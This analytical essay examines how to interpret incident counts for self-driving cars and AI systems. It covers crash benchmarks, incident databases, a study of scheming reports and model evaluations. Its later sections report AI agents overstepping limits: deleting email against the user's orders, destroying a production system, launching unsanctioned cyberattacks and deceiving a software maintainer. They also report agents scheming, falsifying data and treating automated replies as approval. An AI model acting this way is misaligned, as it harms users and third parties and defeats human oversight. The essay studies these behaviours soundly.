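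Waymo's poor showing in San Francisco may partly reflect minor human crashes missing from California's records. Arizona requires drivers to report damage above $300, while California's threshold is $1,000. Chen and colleagues also note that some Californian police agencies report only some of their damage-only crashes to the state, or none. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported human crashes in the San Francisco area and 29% in Phoenix, as one would expect if many minor Californian crashes were missing. For injury crashes alone, Waymo's advantage is nearly the same in the two cities, although it had only five such crashes in San Francisco and seven in Phoenix. In 2025, Waymo stopped displaying comparisons of police-reported crashes on its safety pages, citing a systematic problem with California's data (Waymo, 2025).

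San Francisco also shows how far two reasonable benchmarks can differ. Its human drivers have 6.71 injury crashes per million miles in Waymo's comparison, the highest rate of any city there, but only 1.27 in the IIHS comparison, the lowest. Waymo's correction for unreported crashes explains a factor of 1.47, and reweighting towards busier streets explains at most a similar factor, which leaves a factor of at least 2.4. Much of that is probably because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland and other places around the bay, while Waymo started from San Francisco County, a denser area where it did most of its driving. If we correct the IIHS rate for unreported injuries and compare it with Waymo's published rate of 0.67, Waymo's advantage in San Francisco falls from 90% to about 64%.

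IIHS did not adjust for the time of day either. Of Waymo's reportable crashes, 41% happened in the dark, compared with 27% of the human ones, which is consistent with Waymo driving more of its miles at night. Both simplifications probably make the human benchmark too low, so Waymo's advantage may be larger than 68%. On the other hand, nearly half of Waymo's reportable crashes were on roads with limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human crashes (the limit was unknown for another 24%). If Waymo avoided fast roads, its miles may have been easier in that respect.

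### Empty cars

A driverless taxi on its way to a customer is empty, so a crash puts at least one fewer person at risk than if a human were driving. Of Waymo's 64 reportable crashes, 31 involved an empty car. In Jang's data, which include other companies, 14% of fairly serious crashes with an empty driverless car injured someone, compared with 44% when the car was occupied and 66% of comparable crashes with human drivers. Jang estimates that empty cars account for about 42% of the gap in severity between driverless and human crashes.

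Whether to correct for empty cars depends on the question. They have no occupants to injure, which makes the driving look better than it is, so a study of driving skill should allow for them. But a city that wants fewer injuries benefits from having fewer people in crashes, unless the empty trips add enough traffic to cause extra crashes. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that airbag crashes show about the same reduction as injury crashes. This is good evidence that empty cars explain only a small part of Waymo's overall advantage.

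### The 2025 change in the federal order

On 16 June 2025, the third amendment to NHTSA's crash-reporting order introduced property-damage thresholds close to those for police reports, so companies no longer have to report every minor contact. A graph of reported crashes that spans this date will probably show a fall, or slower growth, unrelated to how the cars drive.

Based on the IIHS figures, Waymo's driverless crash count would have been 64 instead of 372, or 83% lower, if the new rule had applied from the start and had excluded exactly the crashes that the researchers judged too minor. The actual effect is likely to be smaller, because a light knock to an expensive sensor can exceed a damage threshold that a dented bumper would not. Comparisons across the rule change are more reliable for crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, which companies had to report under both rules.

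Towing is not an objective standard here, because companies tow a driverless car that cannot resume driving itself, even if it is barely scratched. Jang found 791 crashes in which only the driverless car was towed and 159 in which the other vehicle was. Damage cannot explain the difference, because the driverless car was usually standing still when the other vehicle hit it.

### Companies that do not publish their mileage

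The federal order requires companies to report crashes but not miles. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) says this makes it impossible to know how often other companies' vehicles crash. The 736 crashes included 50 reportable ones involving cars from Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and 10 from Zoox, but these counts don't show which company's cars were safer. Waymo's own reportable driverless crashes rose from 16 in 2023 to 47 in 2024, but its miles more than quadrupled, so its crash rate fell by a third.

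Cruise was once a partial exception, because it had to report its mileage to California's regulator. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used about 750,000 of Cruise's driverless miles in San Francisco and calculated a crash rate significantly above that of human ride-hail drivers, while Waymo's was below it. Cruise withdrew its driverless cars in late 2023 after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Its record is a reason not to assume that Waymo's results hold for the rest of the industry.

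Separating out driverless crashes takes care because companies record the operator differently. Waymo enters "none" for the type of operator, while Cruise entered a remote operator. An analyst who selects "none" to find driverless crashes from 2021 to 2024 therefore gets 455 Waymo crashes and one other.

Jang compares how often drivers strike and are struck in rear-end crashes, which avoids the need for mileage data. Each such crash has one striking driver and one struck driver, so the ratio of the two across all human drivers is 1. If the number of times a fleet is struck reflects how much it drives, its ratio measures how often it hits others for the distance it drives. In fairly serious rear-end crashes, the ratio for driverless cars was about 0.12. Cars that brake abruptly would also have a low ratio, because they would be hit more often. This probably does not explain the result for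 Waymo, because Teoh and colleagues found that other vehicles ran into the back of its cars 40% less often per mile than into the back of human-driven cars, although the difference was not quite statistically significant.

With Waymo excluded, Jang's ratio is 0.14, but the confidence interval is wide, from 0 to 0.45. Even so, the other companies' cars also seem to be hit from behind much more often than they hit the vehicle in front. The ratio doesn't measure crashes per mile, so a fleet could have the same ratio and still crash twice as often per mile as human drivers.

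## What counts of AI incidents can and cannot show

Few laws require companies to report AI failures, so researchers who want to know whether AI systems are causing more harm rely mostly on databases built from news stories. For most of these systems, nobody publishes a measure of use comparable to a car's mileage.

The two main sources of AI incident counts are the AI Incident Database, a crowdsourced collection, and the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, which belongs to the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. The AI Incident Database held 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports about them on 13 October 2025, according to *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026). For an incident to become an entry, someone has to notice that an AI system has gone wrong, a journalist usually has to write about it, and someone has to submit or collect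 the story. The database accepts near misses and software faults as well as injuries. The OECD monitor also counts hazards, or potential dangers.

The amount of harm therefore varies from one entry to another. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, searched both sources for cases in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm by an American user, or failed to discourage it. The OECD monitor had 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After removing duplicates and general articles, the researchers were left with one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

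The size of the rise in AI incidents depends on what one counts. Matches in the AI Incident Database rose sixfold, from 2 for 2024 to 12 for 2025. A language model's estimate of how many instances of harm those entries described rose at least five-thousandfold, from 2 to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of that increase came from two entries, one about an OpenAI statement on how many of its users show signs of suicidal thoughts and one about chatbot characters that seemed designed to promote harm.

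### Use, harm per use and reporting

For AI systems, exposure (*T*) can mean conversations, hours of use or runs of an agent (an AI system that takes actions itself to complete a task). The recording probability (*q*) depends largely on press coverage. Mengesha and colleagues note that news-based databases are more likely to include sudden, dramatic events reported in English than slow or widespread harms.

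The databases can also influence the press they draw on. Abraham and colleagues describe how the AI Incident Database announced on its blog in 2026 that deepfake fraud, which uses fabricated images, videos or recordings of real people, was "now a default business model". Four days later, the Guardian ran a story headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds". Its readers might well be quicker to report the next case.

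Mengesha and colleagues tried to separate the amount of use from the harm per use in their chatbot example. OpenAI said in October 2025 that about 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. They applied that share to an estimate of all American chatbot users and got about 4 million such conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. Based on OpenAI's test results, they assumed that the chatbot responded badly 60% of the time until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% for the rest of the year.

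| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations about suicide or self-harm | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
| Conversations with a bad response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Share with a bad response | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |

On these figures, total harm rose while harm per conversation fell. This usefully corrects a bare count of news stories, but the estimated improvement comes entirely from OpenAI's tests of its own models. The researchers did not measure harm separately. They calculated the number of bad responses by multiplying the number of conversations by the assumed share. If other companies' chatbots improved less than OpenAI's, the true fall was smaller. The researchers also applied the 0.15% figure, which dates from late 2025, to both years, although people may have become more willing to confide in chatbots over that time. After allowing for uncertainty in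 their inputs, Mengesha and colleagues give a 59% probability that use rose and harm per conversation fell, and a 10% probability that both rose. The remaining 32% covers cases where the changes were too small to classify.

The yearly totals also hide a reversal. If the share of bad responses really fell from 60% in July 2025 to 8% in October, the monthly number of bad responses would have fallen by nearly three-quarters even if use had doubled over those three months. Yet the total for 2025 is higher than the total for 2024, so someone comparing the two years would conclude that the problem was still growing.

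This approach works less well for crimes. People who use AI for cyberattacks or deepfake scams do not disclose how often they try, and their failures go unreported. Mengesha and colleagues concluded that they could not classify the trend for either crime.

### Testing the database against California's collision reports

Abraham and colleagues borrowed their corrections from public health agencies, which have long had to track diseases using late and incomplete reports. They make up to three adjustments to the monthly count of incidents:

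- *Delay.* News of an incident involving a self-driving car took an average of 170 days to appear, so the most recent months always look quieter than they were. If half of a month's incidents are usually known by now, the researchers double the count for that month.
- *Exposure.* They divide the count by a measure of use, such as miles driven.
- *Attention.* They use Google searches to estimate how many reports came from public interest in the subject.

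Rules then place each month in one of six phases, from "no evidenced occurrence" through "rapid expansion" to "rare and mitigated". The phases are meant to indicate how worried a government should be.

The researchers could check this method on self-driving cars because California requires every company that tests them there to report collisions within ten days. They took 75 incidents from the database, dating from 2014 to early 2025, and compared the later ones with the state's collision reports. The correlation between the monthly counts was only 0.123, where 1 means the counts rise and fall together perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. Shifting one series by two months to allow for slow reporting raised the correlation to 0.199, but it was still not statistically significant.

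The phases matched no better. The database and the collision reports put the same month in the same phase 15.3% of the time, when chance alone would produce 9.7%. A statistic called kappa expresses the agreement beyond chance as a share of the most that was possible:

**κ = (0.153 − 0.097) / (1 − 0.097) = 0.062**

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The phases inferred from press reports were therefore almost useless as a guide to those inferred from mandatory reports.

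Part of this failure comes from how few incidents the database contains. It had none at all in 46 of the 85 months compared, and the rules put an empty month in the "no evidenced occurrence" phase. The collision reports never fell into that phase, so those 46 months could not match. In the other 39 months the two sources agreed 13 times, compared with about 8 expected by chance. This is a little better than the kappa suggests, though still poor. (The paper dates the comparison from January 2019 to February 2025, which is only 74 months, so something is wrong with either the dates or the count.)

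The two sources also cover different events. The database's 75 incidents include the death of a pedestrian in Arizona, a navigation app that sent drivers towards a wildfire and allegations that Tesla had exaggerated what its cars could do. None of these is a collision by a self-driving test car in California. Even if the press had reported every such event, the database's counts would not have tracked the state's collisions, so we cannot use the low correlation to measure how much the press missed.

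The suspension of Cruise's robotaxis in October 2023 is better evidence of a problem with reporting. Cruise's collisions in the state's records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. But the AI Incident Database recorded more incidents per month, on average, in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before, which Abraham and colleagues attribute to a burst of press coverage. The increase was not statistically significant, but the database's counts did not show that a large fleet had stopped operating.

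### The rate per mile

For December 2020 to November 2024, Abraham and colleagues could divide the database's incidents by the miles that companies reported to California, which gave 39 incidents over 23.4 million miles, or 1.67 per million miles. The number of incidents stayed roughly flat while the rate fell by 0.023 a month. The researchers took this as a sign that the incidents came from growth in driving rather than from cars becoming more dangerous.

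The fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.274). If the true rate were constant, a trend at least this strong would appear by chance about 27% of the time. A rough 95% confidence interval based on that p-value runs from a fall of 0.065 incidents per million miles each month to a rise of 0.019. Over four years, that would be anything from a fall of about 3 to a rise of almost 1, so the data don't show whether the cars became safer.

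The mileage figures are doubtful. They peak in August 2023, although Waymo drove more than four times as many driverless miles in 2024 as in 2023. The figures come from companies *testing* cars, so they probably leave out much of Waymo's commercial taxi service. If so, the true rate fell faster than the calculation suggests. The calculation also divides incidents from several states by miles from California alone.

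Abraham and colleagues conclude that panels of experts should use the data to decide the phase, rather than rely on a formula. To show that this could work, they read the database's entries and picked out Waymo's first Californian incident in 2016, a Cruise crash in June 2022 and the October 2023 accident that ended Cruise's service. All three were turning points for the industry, but the researchers already knew its history, so it is hard to say how much they learned from the entries. A fairer test would be to give experts the entries for an industry whose mandatory records they had not seen, then compare their judgement with those records.

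### Deepfakes and the popularity of software

No authority records how many deepfakes people make, so Abraham and colleagues used stars on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, as a substitute for exposure. Users star a project to bookmark it. The researchers added up the stars of eight deepfake programs and halved each star's value every two years, since old software falls out of use.

The database contains 296 deepfake incidents, and the rate rose from about 0.2 a month before mid-2020 to 13.2 a month in February to September 2025. The researchers compared each month's count with a prediction and found that incidents stayed above the predicted level for 43 months from March 2022. They call this an "endemic" phase and report that the finding holds under changes to most of their settings. They say the phases describe reporting in relation to the availability of software and don't measure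 risk per use.

Stars are a weak measure of use. A student who stars a program and never opens it counts as much as a gang that uses it to make thousands of fake calls, and people who use a commercial app aren't counted at all. The choice of scale also affects the incident rate. The researchers rescaled their index to run from 10 to 100, so it cannot rise more than tenfold however much the software spreads. With a range of 1 to 100, it could have risen a hundredfold, and the same incidents would have given a much lower rate per unit of exposure.

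The prediction method creates another difficulty because it includes a smooth curve over time, as well as the stars and the number of Google searches for "deepfake". The curve absorbs any steady growth in harm, so the result shows only departures from it. By this measure, the most recent months look almost normal. But in Abraham and colleagues' own figures, incidents rose about 66-fold and the index can have risen no more than tenfold, so incidents per unit of available software must be at least six times their original level. Abraham and colleagues suggest that this rate may have returned to its original level, but the recent months must look almost normal because of the curve and the search figures.

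Correcting for public attention carries the same risk as matching patients to their neighbours. People may search for "deepfake" because they have read a sensational story or because someone has used one to defraud a relative. In the second case, harm causes the searches, so adjusting for them removes some of the harm that the researchers wanted to measure. The estimated effect of searches was large but uncertain. An increase of about 24 points on Google's 100-point scale went with 88% more incidents (p = 0.121).

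### A fivefold rise in reports of scheming

In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, looked for cases of AI scheming that people had posted on X (formerly Twitter) with a screenshot or a link to the conversation. An AI system is scheming when it secretly pursues goals its users or developers did not intend. Most evidence of scheming comes from experiments, which may not reflect how the systems behave in ordinary use. By collecting users' own reports, the researchers tried to avoid the delays of press coverage and journalists' choices about what to cover.

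The researchers collected 3.4 million posts between October 2025 and March 2026. A cheap language model discarded about 95% of them as irrelevant, leaving 183,420. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.6, then scored each remaining post from 0 to 9 for how convincingly it showed scheming or related behavior, such as an agent openly disobeying an instruction. The researchers kept the 895 posts that scored at least 5. After they removed duplicates, 698 incidents remained.

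| | 12 Oct – 12 Nov 2025 | 9 Feb – 12 Mar 2026 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scheming-related incidents | 65 | 319 | 4.9-fold |
| Posts that passed the first screening | 31,159 | 53,449 | 1.7-fold |
| Posts with a negative reaction to AI | 151,683 | 192,479 | 1.3-fold |

The lower two rows are meant to correct for attention. If people were only talking more about misbehaving AI systems, convincing incidents should have increased about as fast as the posts. They increased almost three times as fast, which is fairly good evidence that talk alone does not explain the rise. It does less to rule out the possibility, which the researchers acknowledge, that people began to post better evidence. Of the 698 incidents, 516 scored exactly 5, the lowest score that counted. If users learned to include fuller screenshots, many posts that would have scored 4 in October could have scored 5 in February.

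Ordinary scoring errors are less of a worry. The model agreed with a pair of human reviewers slightly better than they agreed with each other, though the check covered only 52 posts. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one irrelevant post in every thousand, it would add about 31 false incidents in the first month and 53 in the last. Real incidents would then have risen from 34 to 266, nearly eightfold. A constant error rate would therefore make the increase look smaller than it was, so scoring errors could create the increase only if their rate grew.

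### Hours of use and permissions

The number of posts depends on how many people are talking and is a poor measure of how long their agents work. In an invented example, 10,000 people each run a coding agent for one hour a day in October. By February, 12,000 people each run one for four hours a day because they have started leaving it to work alone. Agent-hours rise 4.8-fold, and so do incidents if each hour is as risky as before. But only 20% more people are using agents, so the number of people complaining about AI may hardly change. Dividing incidents by posts would then make the agents look about four times as risky as before.

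Posts also don't show what permissions an AI had. In one reported incident, an agent with access to a user's email deleted or archived hundreds of messages while the user repeatedly told it to stop. In another, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, ran a command that destroyed a production system containing two and a half years of students' work. A chatbot that can only write replies could not have done either, whatever its goals. If users in October approved each command by hand and users in February let the agent run freely, the same model would cause more incidents in February, and the increase in harm would be real but due to the change in setting.

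Something like this probably happened, though nobody has measured how much. OpenClaw, a free program for running agents, came out in November 2025, and several companies released models better suited to working alone during the study period. Shaffer Shane and colleagues accept that the rise could come from wider use of agents, more intensive use or changes in reporting. They say that measuring how inclined a model is to scheme would require the number of interactions in which it could have schemed but did not, which they don't have.

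The researchers also list problems that affect the level of the count more than the trend. Some screenshots may be fake. Users of X are unusually likely to work in technology, and companies often forbid employees to share what their agents do. An agent that deletes the wrong folder may simply have misunderstood its instructions. They think such mistakes could explain many of the more serious cases, including lost databases.

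The count would also miss scheming that an agent hid well, because users can post a screenshot only after noticing that something is wrong. If future models became more deceptive and better at deception, recorded incidents could fall while actual scheming increased, so a drop in the count would deserve as much suspicion as a rise.

### An insurance paper finds incidents growing more slowly than use

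*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) covers a longer period and appears to reach the opposite result. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which carried out the analysis and has a commercial interest in AI insurance. An insurer would like to know the rate of AI incidents per unit of use, similar to road deaths per mile. Since nobody collects the data needed to calculate this, the paper builds one index for incidents and another for use, sets both at 1 in 2023, and compares how fast they grew.

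The incident index averages four series:

1. incidents in the AI Incident Database that involve generative AI, such as chatbots and image generators
2. OpenAI's published figures on complaints, content removals and reports of suspected child abuse material
3. Anthropic's published figures on banned accounts and on the same kind of abuse reports
4. lawsuits about generative AI, of which there were 173 over the three years

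The usage index combines the number of people using ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, daily messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and, with double weight, what businesses spend on access to models.

By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.196, so incidents per unit of use appear to have fallen by about 80% in two years. Removing any one series leaves the ratio between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level, so the fall does not depend on any single series.

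Removing two sources at a time leads to one exception. Without the Incident Database and the lawsuits, the incident index jumps to 145.8 and the ratio rises steeply. The paper attributes this partly to missing data, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's figures barely cover 2023. That explanation is reasonable, but it means the reported decline depends heavily on press stories and lawsuits. Both are likely to grow more slowly than use even if the technology gets no safer. A newspaper that reported on a lawyer citing invented cases in 2023 may not cover the fiftieth lawyer to do it in 2025, and most people who suffer a small loss will not sue.

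Trout and colleagues suspect that a growing share of incidents goes unreported. Their result could arise with no change in harm per use only if the share of incidents reaching the index had fallen to about a fifth of its 2023 level. That is a large drop, but use grew much faster than journalists' interest in ordinary chatbot mistakes, and the paper's figures cannot rule out such a drop.

In the company figures, the incident index rises when Anthropic bans an account or OpenAI removes a piece of content, even though the action may have prevented harm. Better detection therefore looks like more incidents, and as Trout and colleagues point out, this would mean that harm per use fell more than it appears. The paper includes only one comparison within a single company. From 2024 to 2025, OpenAI's complaints, removals and abuse reports grew 5.1-fold while messages to ChatGPT grew 5.8-fold, so incidents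 per message fell by about 12%. That is far less than the combined index suggests, but one year of figures from a company whose detection was changing is weak evidence about harm.

The measures of use are also uneven. Newer models "reason" at length before they answer, so they process far more text for the same question. Google runs AI on ordinary searches, which also adds to the total. Business spending grew 25-fold and lawsuits threefold. A rate per dollar and a rate per customer could therefore differ considerably for the same product. Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional and warn that three yearly figures are too few for a formal test of the trend. They also say that the ratio does not measure how severe the incidents are.

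### How both findings can be true

Both papers find that recorded incidents rose. Shaffer Shane and colleagues' study of scheming counts incidents without adjusting for use. Trout and colleagues' insurance paper divides incidents by use, and that ratio fell because use grew faster than incidents. The two papers' periods overlap by less than three months, from October 2025 to the end of that year. The scheming study mostly concerns agents, while the insurance paper's data come mainly from consumers and chatbots.

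An invented example shows how the overall rate can fall while agents cause many more incidents:

| | Uses, year 1 | Incidents per million | Uses, year 2 | Incidents per million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot conversations | 1,000 million | 1 | 5,000 million | 0.5 |
| Agent runs | 10 million | 20 | 50 million | 20 |
| All | 1,010 million | 1.19 | 5,050 million | 0.69 |

Incidents involving agents rise from 200 to 1,000, which is about the increase Shaffer Shane and colleagues found. The overall rate falls by 42%, while the risk per agent run stays the same. If agents had become 50% more dangerous, with 30 incidents per million runs, the overall rate would still have fallen by a third. An insurer deciding what to charge a company for its agents would learn very little from the overall rate in the bottom row.

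General growth in AI use is too slow to explain the 4.9-fold rise in the scheming study. The usage index grew about 4.4-fold a year, and at that pace it would have risen by only about 60% over the roughly four months between the study's first and last months. Agent use would have to have grown 4.9-fold in that time to explain the whole rise, which is possible for a new kind of product that people were just beginning to leave running unattended. But agent use may have only doubled, with the rest of the rise coming from wider permissions, better screenshots or worse behaviour.

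### New reporting laws

Laws that require companies to report incidents should eventually give researchers better data than press stories do. At first, however, they could make the trend harder to read, because raising the recording probability could push counts up even while harm fell, as in the invented example of patients leaving hospital.

The existing laws are unlikely to have much of this effect on public databases. Mengesha and colleagues describe the three main ones as they stood in May 2026:

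| Law | Who must report | What they must report | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A handful of developers of the most advanced models | Catastrophic-scale harm, security breaches and loss of control | Already in force |
| New York's RAISE Act | A similarly small group | Similar events | From 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Providers and deployers of "high-risk" systems, and providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | "Serious incidents", which Mengesha and colleagues consider too narrow a category | In stages |

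The EU has since postponed its rules for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). The duties on general-purpose models have a separate timetable and already apply.

None of the three laws requires governments to publish individual reports. In the EU, reports on high-risk systems go to national authorities and reports on general-purpose models go to the AI Office, and nobody has to combine them. Mengesha and colleagues therefore expect little increase in public data. A regulator's private count may still rise quickly in the first few years as companies learn what they have to report. If an official quotes that count in a speech, people could think accidents are rising sharply. More incidents may also leak to the press once companies have to write them down.

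Abraham and colleagues propose extending the EU's reporting duty to all types of incident, with legal protection for companies that disclose near misses. This would be good for safety research, but it would also raise the number of reported incidents, so any graph spanning the change would be misleading. The 2025 change to the American crash-reporting order probably lowers the count. In both cases, the simplest remedy is to count under both the old and new definitions for a year or two, so that researchers can see how much of the change in the count comes from the rules.

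### Measuring exposure for agents

A reporting law would improve *q* but leave *T* unknown. Companies that run agents on their own servers could supply *T*, because they can count their agents' tasks and measure how long each one takes. The most useful figures would separate agents by what they were allowed to do, such as reading files, changing them, sending messages or spending money, because an hour with access to a company's live database is a different kind of exposure from an hour spent summarising documents. These figures would not cover free programs such as OpenClaw if people run them on their own computers, although the companies whose models they call could still count the requests.

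A developer can publish a rate without releasing anyone's messages, as OpenAI did with its 0.15% figure for conversations about suicide. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest that developers' internal monitoring could provide similar base rates for scheming. A company could, for example, check a random sample of 100,000 agent runs each month, using the same software, reviewers and procedure. If it found 20 incidents in October and 60 in February, neither press attention nor growth in the number of runs could explain the difference. The company would still have to check whether the February runs were longer, had wider permissions or involved harder tasks.

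## The same AI model under different conditions

A company that suspects wider permissions caused its extra incidents can run the same model again with the old permissions. Nobody could do this with psychiatric patients, because a patient cannot be in hospital and at home at the same time. A developer can start a thousand identical copies of a model, put half in each of two settings, and then run a different model in the same two settings.

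The smallest version of this experiment has two models, A and B, and two settings, 1 and 2. The notation r(A,1) means the incident rate of model A in setting 1.

- **r(A,1) − r(B,1)** is the difference in underlying risk between the models, with setting 1 as the reference setting.
- **r(A,2) − r(A,1)** is the effect of the setting on model A.
- **[r(A,2) − r(A,1)] − [r(B,2) − r(B,1)]** is how much more the change of setting affects A than B. Statisticians call this an interaction. If it is zero, the gap between the models is the same in both settings. If it is large enough, the safer model in one setting is the more dangerous one in the other.

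These comparisons measure behaviour only if someone looks for incidents equally hard in all four cases.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document published with the model, makes this kind of comparison. OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra and an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tasks in realistic office software, with and without a "confirmation policy" that tells the model when it must stop and get the user's approval. The task instructions were ambiguous, so a careless agent could easily make an unapproved purchase or send data to the wrong person.

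| Tasks with an unwanted outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the confirmation policy | 18.8% | 3.4% | 15.4 points |
| With the confirmation policy | 8.0% | 3.0% | 5.0 points |
| Fall due to the policy | 10.8 points | 0.4 points | |

Astra does better in both rows, but the policy helps Sol far more than it helps Astra. If a firm that used Sol without the policy switches to Astra with it, its rate of unwanted outcomes falls from 18.8% to 3.0%, or by 15.8 points. If we count the change of model first, the model accounts for 15.4 points and the policy for 0.4. If we count the policy first, the policy accounts for 10.8 points and the model for 5.0. The change of model therefore accounts for 97% or 32% of the fall, depending on the order. Averaging the two orders, as Kitagawa's formula does for death rates, gives 10.2 points to the model and 5.6 to the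 policy. A firm that changed both at once would know only its rates before and after the switch, and could not calculate any of these shares.

### A ranking that reverses

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published a result on 28 September 2026 that seems to contradict OpenAI's. Its researchers gave models difficult cybersecurity challenges in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access appeared to be on by accident. Everything was simulated, and other language models produced the supposed internet's responses. AISI also turned off the filters that normally block such activity. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs, Sol in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 in none.

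If both models had the same number of runs, rates of 29.2% and 6.3% would require at least 48 runs each, with 14 attacks by Astra and 3 by Sol. Even with so few runs, the gap would be hard to attribute to chance if the runs were independent.

| What the test counted | Who ran it | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completed attacks on out-of-scope software in a simulation | AISI | 6.3% | 29.2% |
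| Attacks on a planted target during very hard hacking problems | OpenAI | 55.4% | 0% |
| Attempts to get round a barrier in office tasks | OpenAI | 64% | 19% |
| Serious misbehaviour in replayed coding tasks | OpenAI | 0.135% | 0.063% |

Astra is the more dangerous model in the first row and the safer one in the rest. The developer ran all the tests in those other rows, so some readers may doubt its new model's good results. But Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tests models for deception, also got a result in Astra's favour. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data in 0.17% of runs and Sol in 36%.

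The first two rows are the most puzzling, because both involve hard hacking problems without the usual safeguards. One possible reason for the reversal is that the rows count different things. AISI's percentages are for *completed* attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If both models had begun an attack in 30% of runs, and Astra had finished nearly all of its attacks while Sol finished one in five, the results would be close to AISI's. This is probably not the whole explanation, since AISI also found that Astra carried out various other attack activities at a higher rate.

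Training may matter too. OpenAI designed the test with the planted target after its agents broke out of a security evaluation and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company says it did not train Astra on traps of this type, though its training penalises cheating and unauthorised actions in other tasks. Astra may have learned to avoid the kind of misconduct OpenAI had in mind, and AISI's simulation may have tested a different kind.

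Astra often asked for permission before attacking, while Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. An automated reply told Astra to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. If a person read the request and refused, Astra's attack rate might drop sharply, but Sol's would stay the same because Sol would not have asked.

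OpenAI's system card describes earlier AISI runs with Astra that measured the effect of the setting very cleanly. When the instructions did not mention whether the internet was in or out of bounds, Astra attacked out-of-scope targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When AISI rewrote the instructions to rule the internet out more explicitly, Astra did so in 2 of 500 (0.4%). Both sets of runs used the same model, so a difference between models cannot explain the thirtyfold fall. The 12% is also well below the 29.2% that AISI published 25 days after the system card, presumably because AISI had changed the test or its way of counting in between. An attack rate for Astra therefore needs to be quoted with the version of the test that produced it.

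Another AISI exercise counted cheating, which AISI defines as an out-of-scope or forbidden action that reaches the goal by a shortcut. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs (67 of 475), Sol in 12.6% and GPT-5.5 in 11.4%. With samples of that size, differences this small could easily be chance. Sol and GPT-5.5 therefore look about equally likely to cheat on a hacking puzzle, though only Sol completed attacks in the September simulation.

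### Ten runs out of 122

The September simulation followed a real incident at the same institute. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026, in which seven models had access to the live internet and the developers' filters were off. AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions by agents against real people or organisations, across ten of the runs. In the most serious, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project by deceiving its maintainer, who refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

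| | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% | 0 |
| All | 122 | 10 | 8% | 19 |

The 8% depends on how often AISI ran each model. If AISI had run all seven equally often and the shares in the table had stayed the same, the average would have been 3.4%.

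The test conditions differed from ordinary use in more important ways. People don't usually ask an AI system to break into a network, and AISI switched off filters that the public versions of these models have. The challenge was very hard, and in a number of runs AISI had misconfigured the instructions so that the agent wrongly believed no permitted solution existed. OpenAI adds that the instructions named several systems as off limits but did not explain how agents could use the internet. Nobody was watching the runs live. An accountant who asks a model to tidy a spreadsheet works under almost none of these conditions, so multiplying her firm's number of runs by 8% would not give a sensible estimate of its incidents. AISI says it cannot yet tell how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

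People disagree about whether the setting or the model causes AI incidents. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell stresses the choices of the people who set up the tests: "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks." Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies in effect that agents from several developers keep using methods nobody authorised, even though the developers have strong commercial reasons to prevent this.

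The figures for each model give some support to both explanations. All seven models worked with open internet access and no live monitoring, yet nine of the ten runs involved Mythos 5, so a permissive setting alone was not enough. The misconfigured instructions were not the only cause either, since some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly. But AISI's summary does not break down the misconfigured runs by model. If most of them were Mythos 5 runs, the table overstates how much that model differs from the others.

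The nine runs were also not independent, because one agent left accounts and instructions in public places, and later agents found and used them. A single early breach can therefore raise the count in later runs.

### When a model takes the setting for a test

An AI model has to infer its surroundings from the text it receives and can get them wrong, whereas a patient on a locked ward knows where he is. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which it had told its model Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected Claude to the real internet. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that an agent in AISI's July runs reasoned that the software site was probably real but seems to have decided that the developers on it were part of the exercise.

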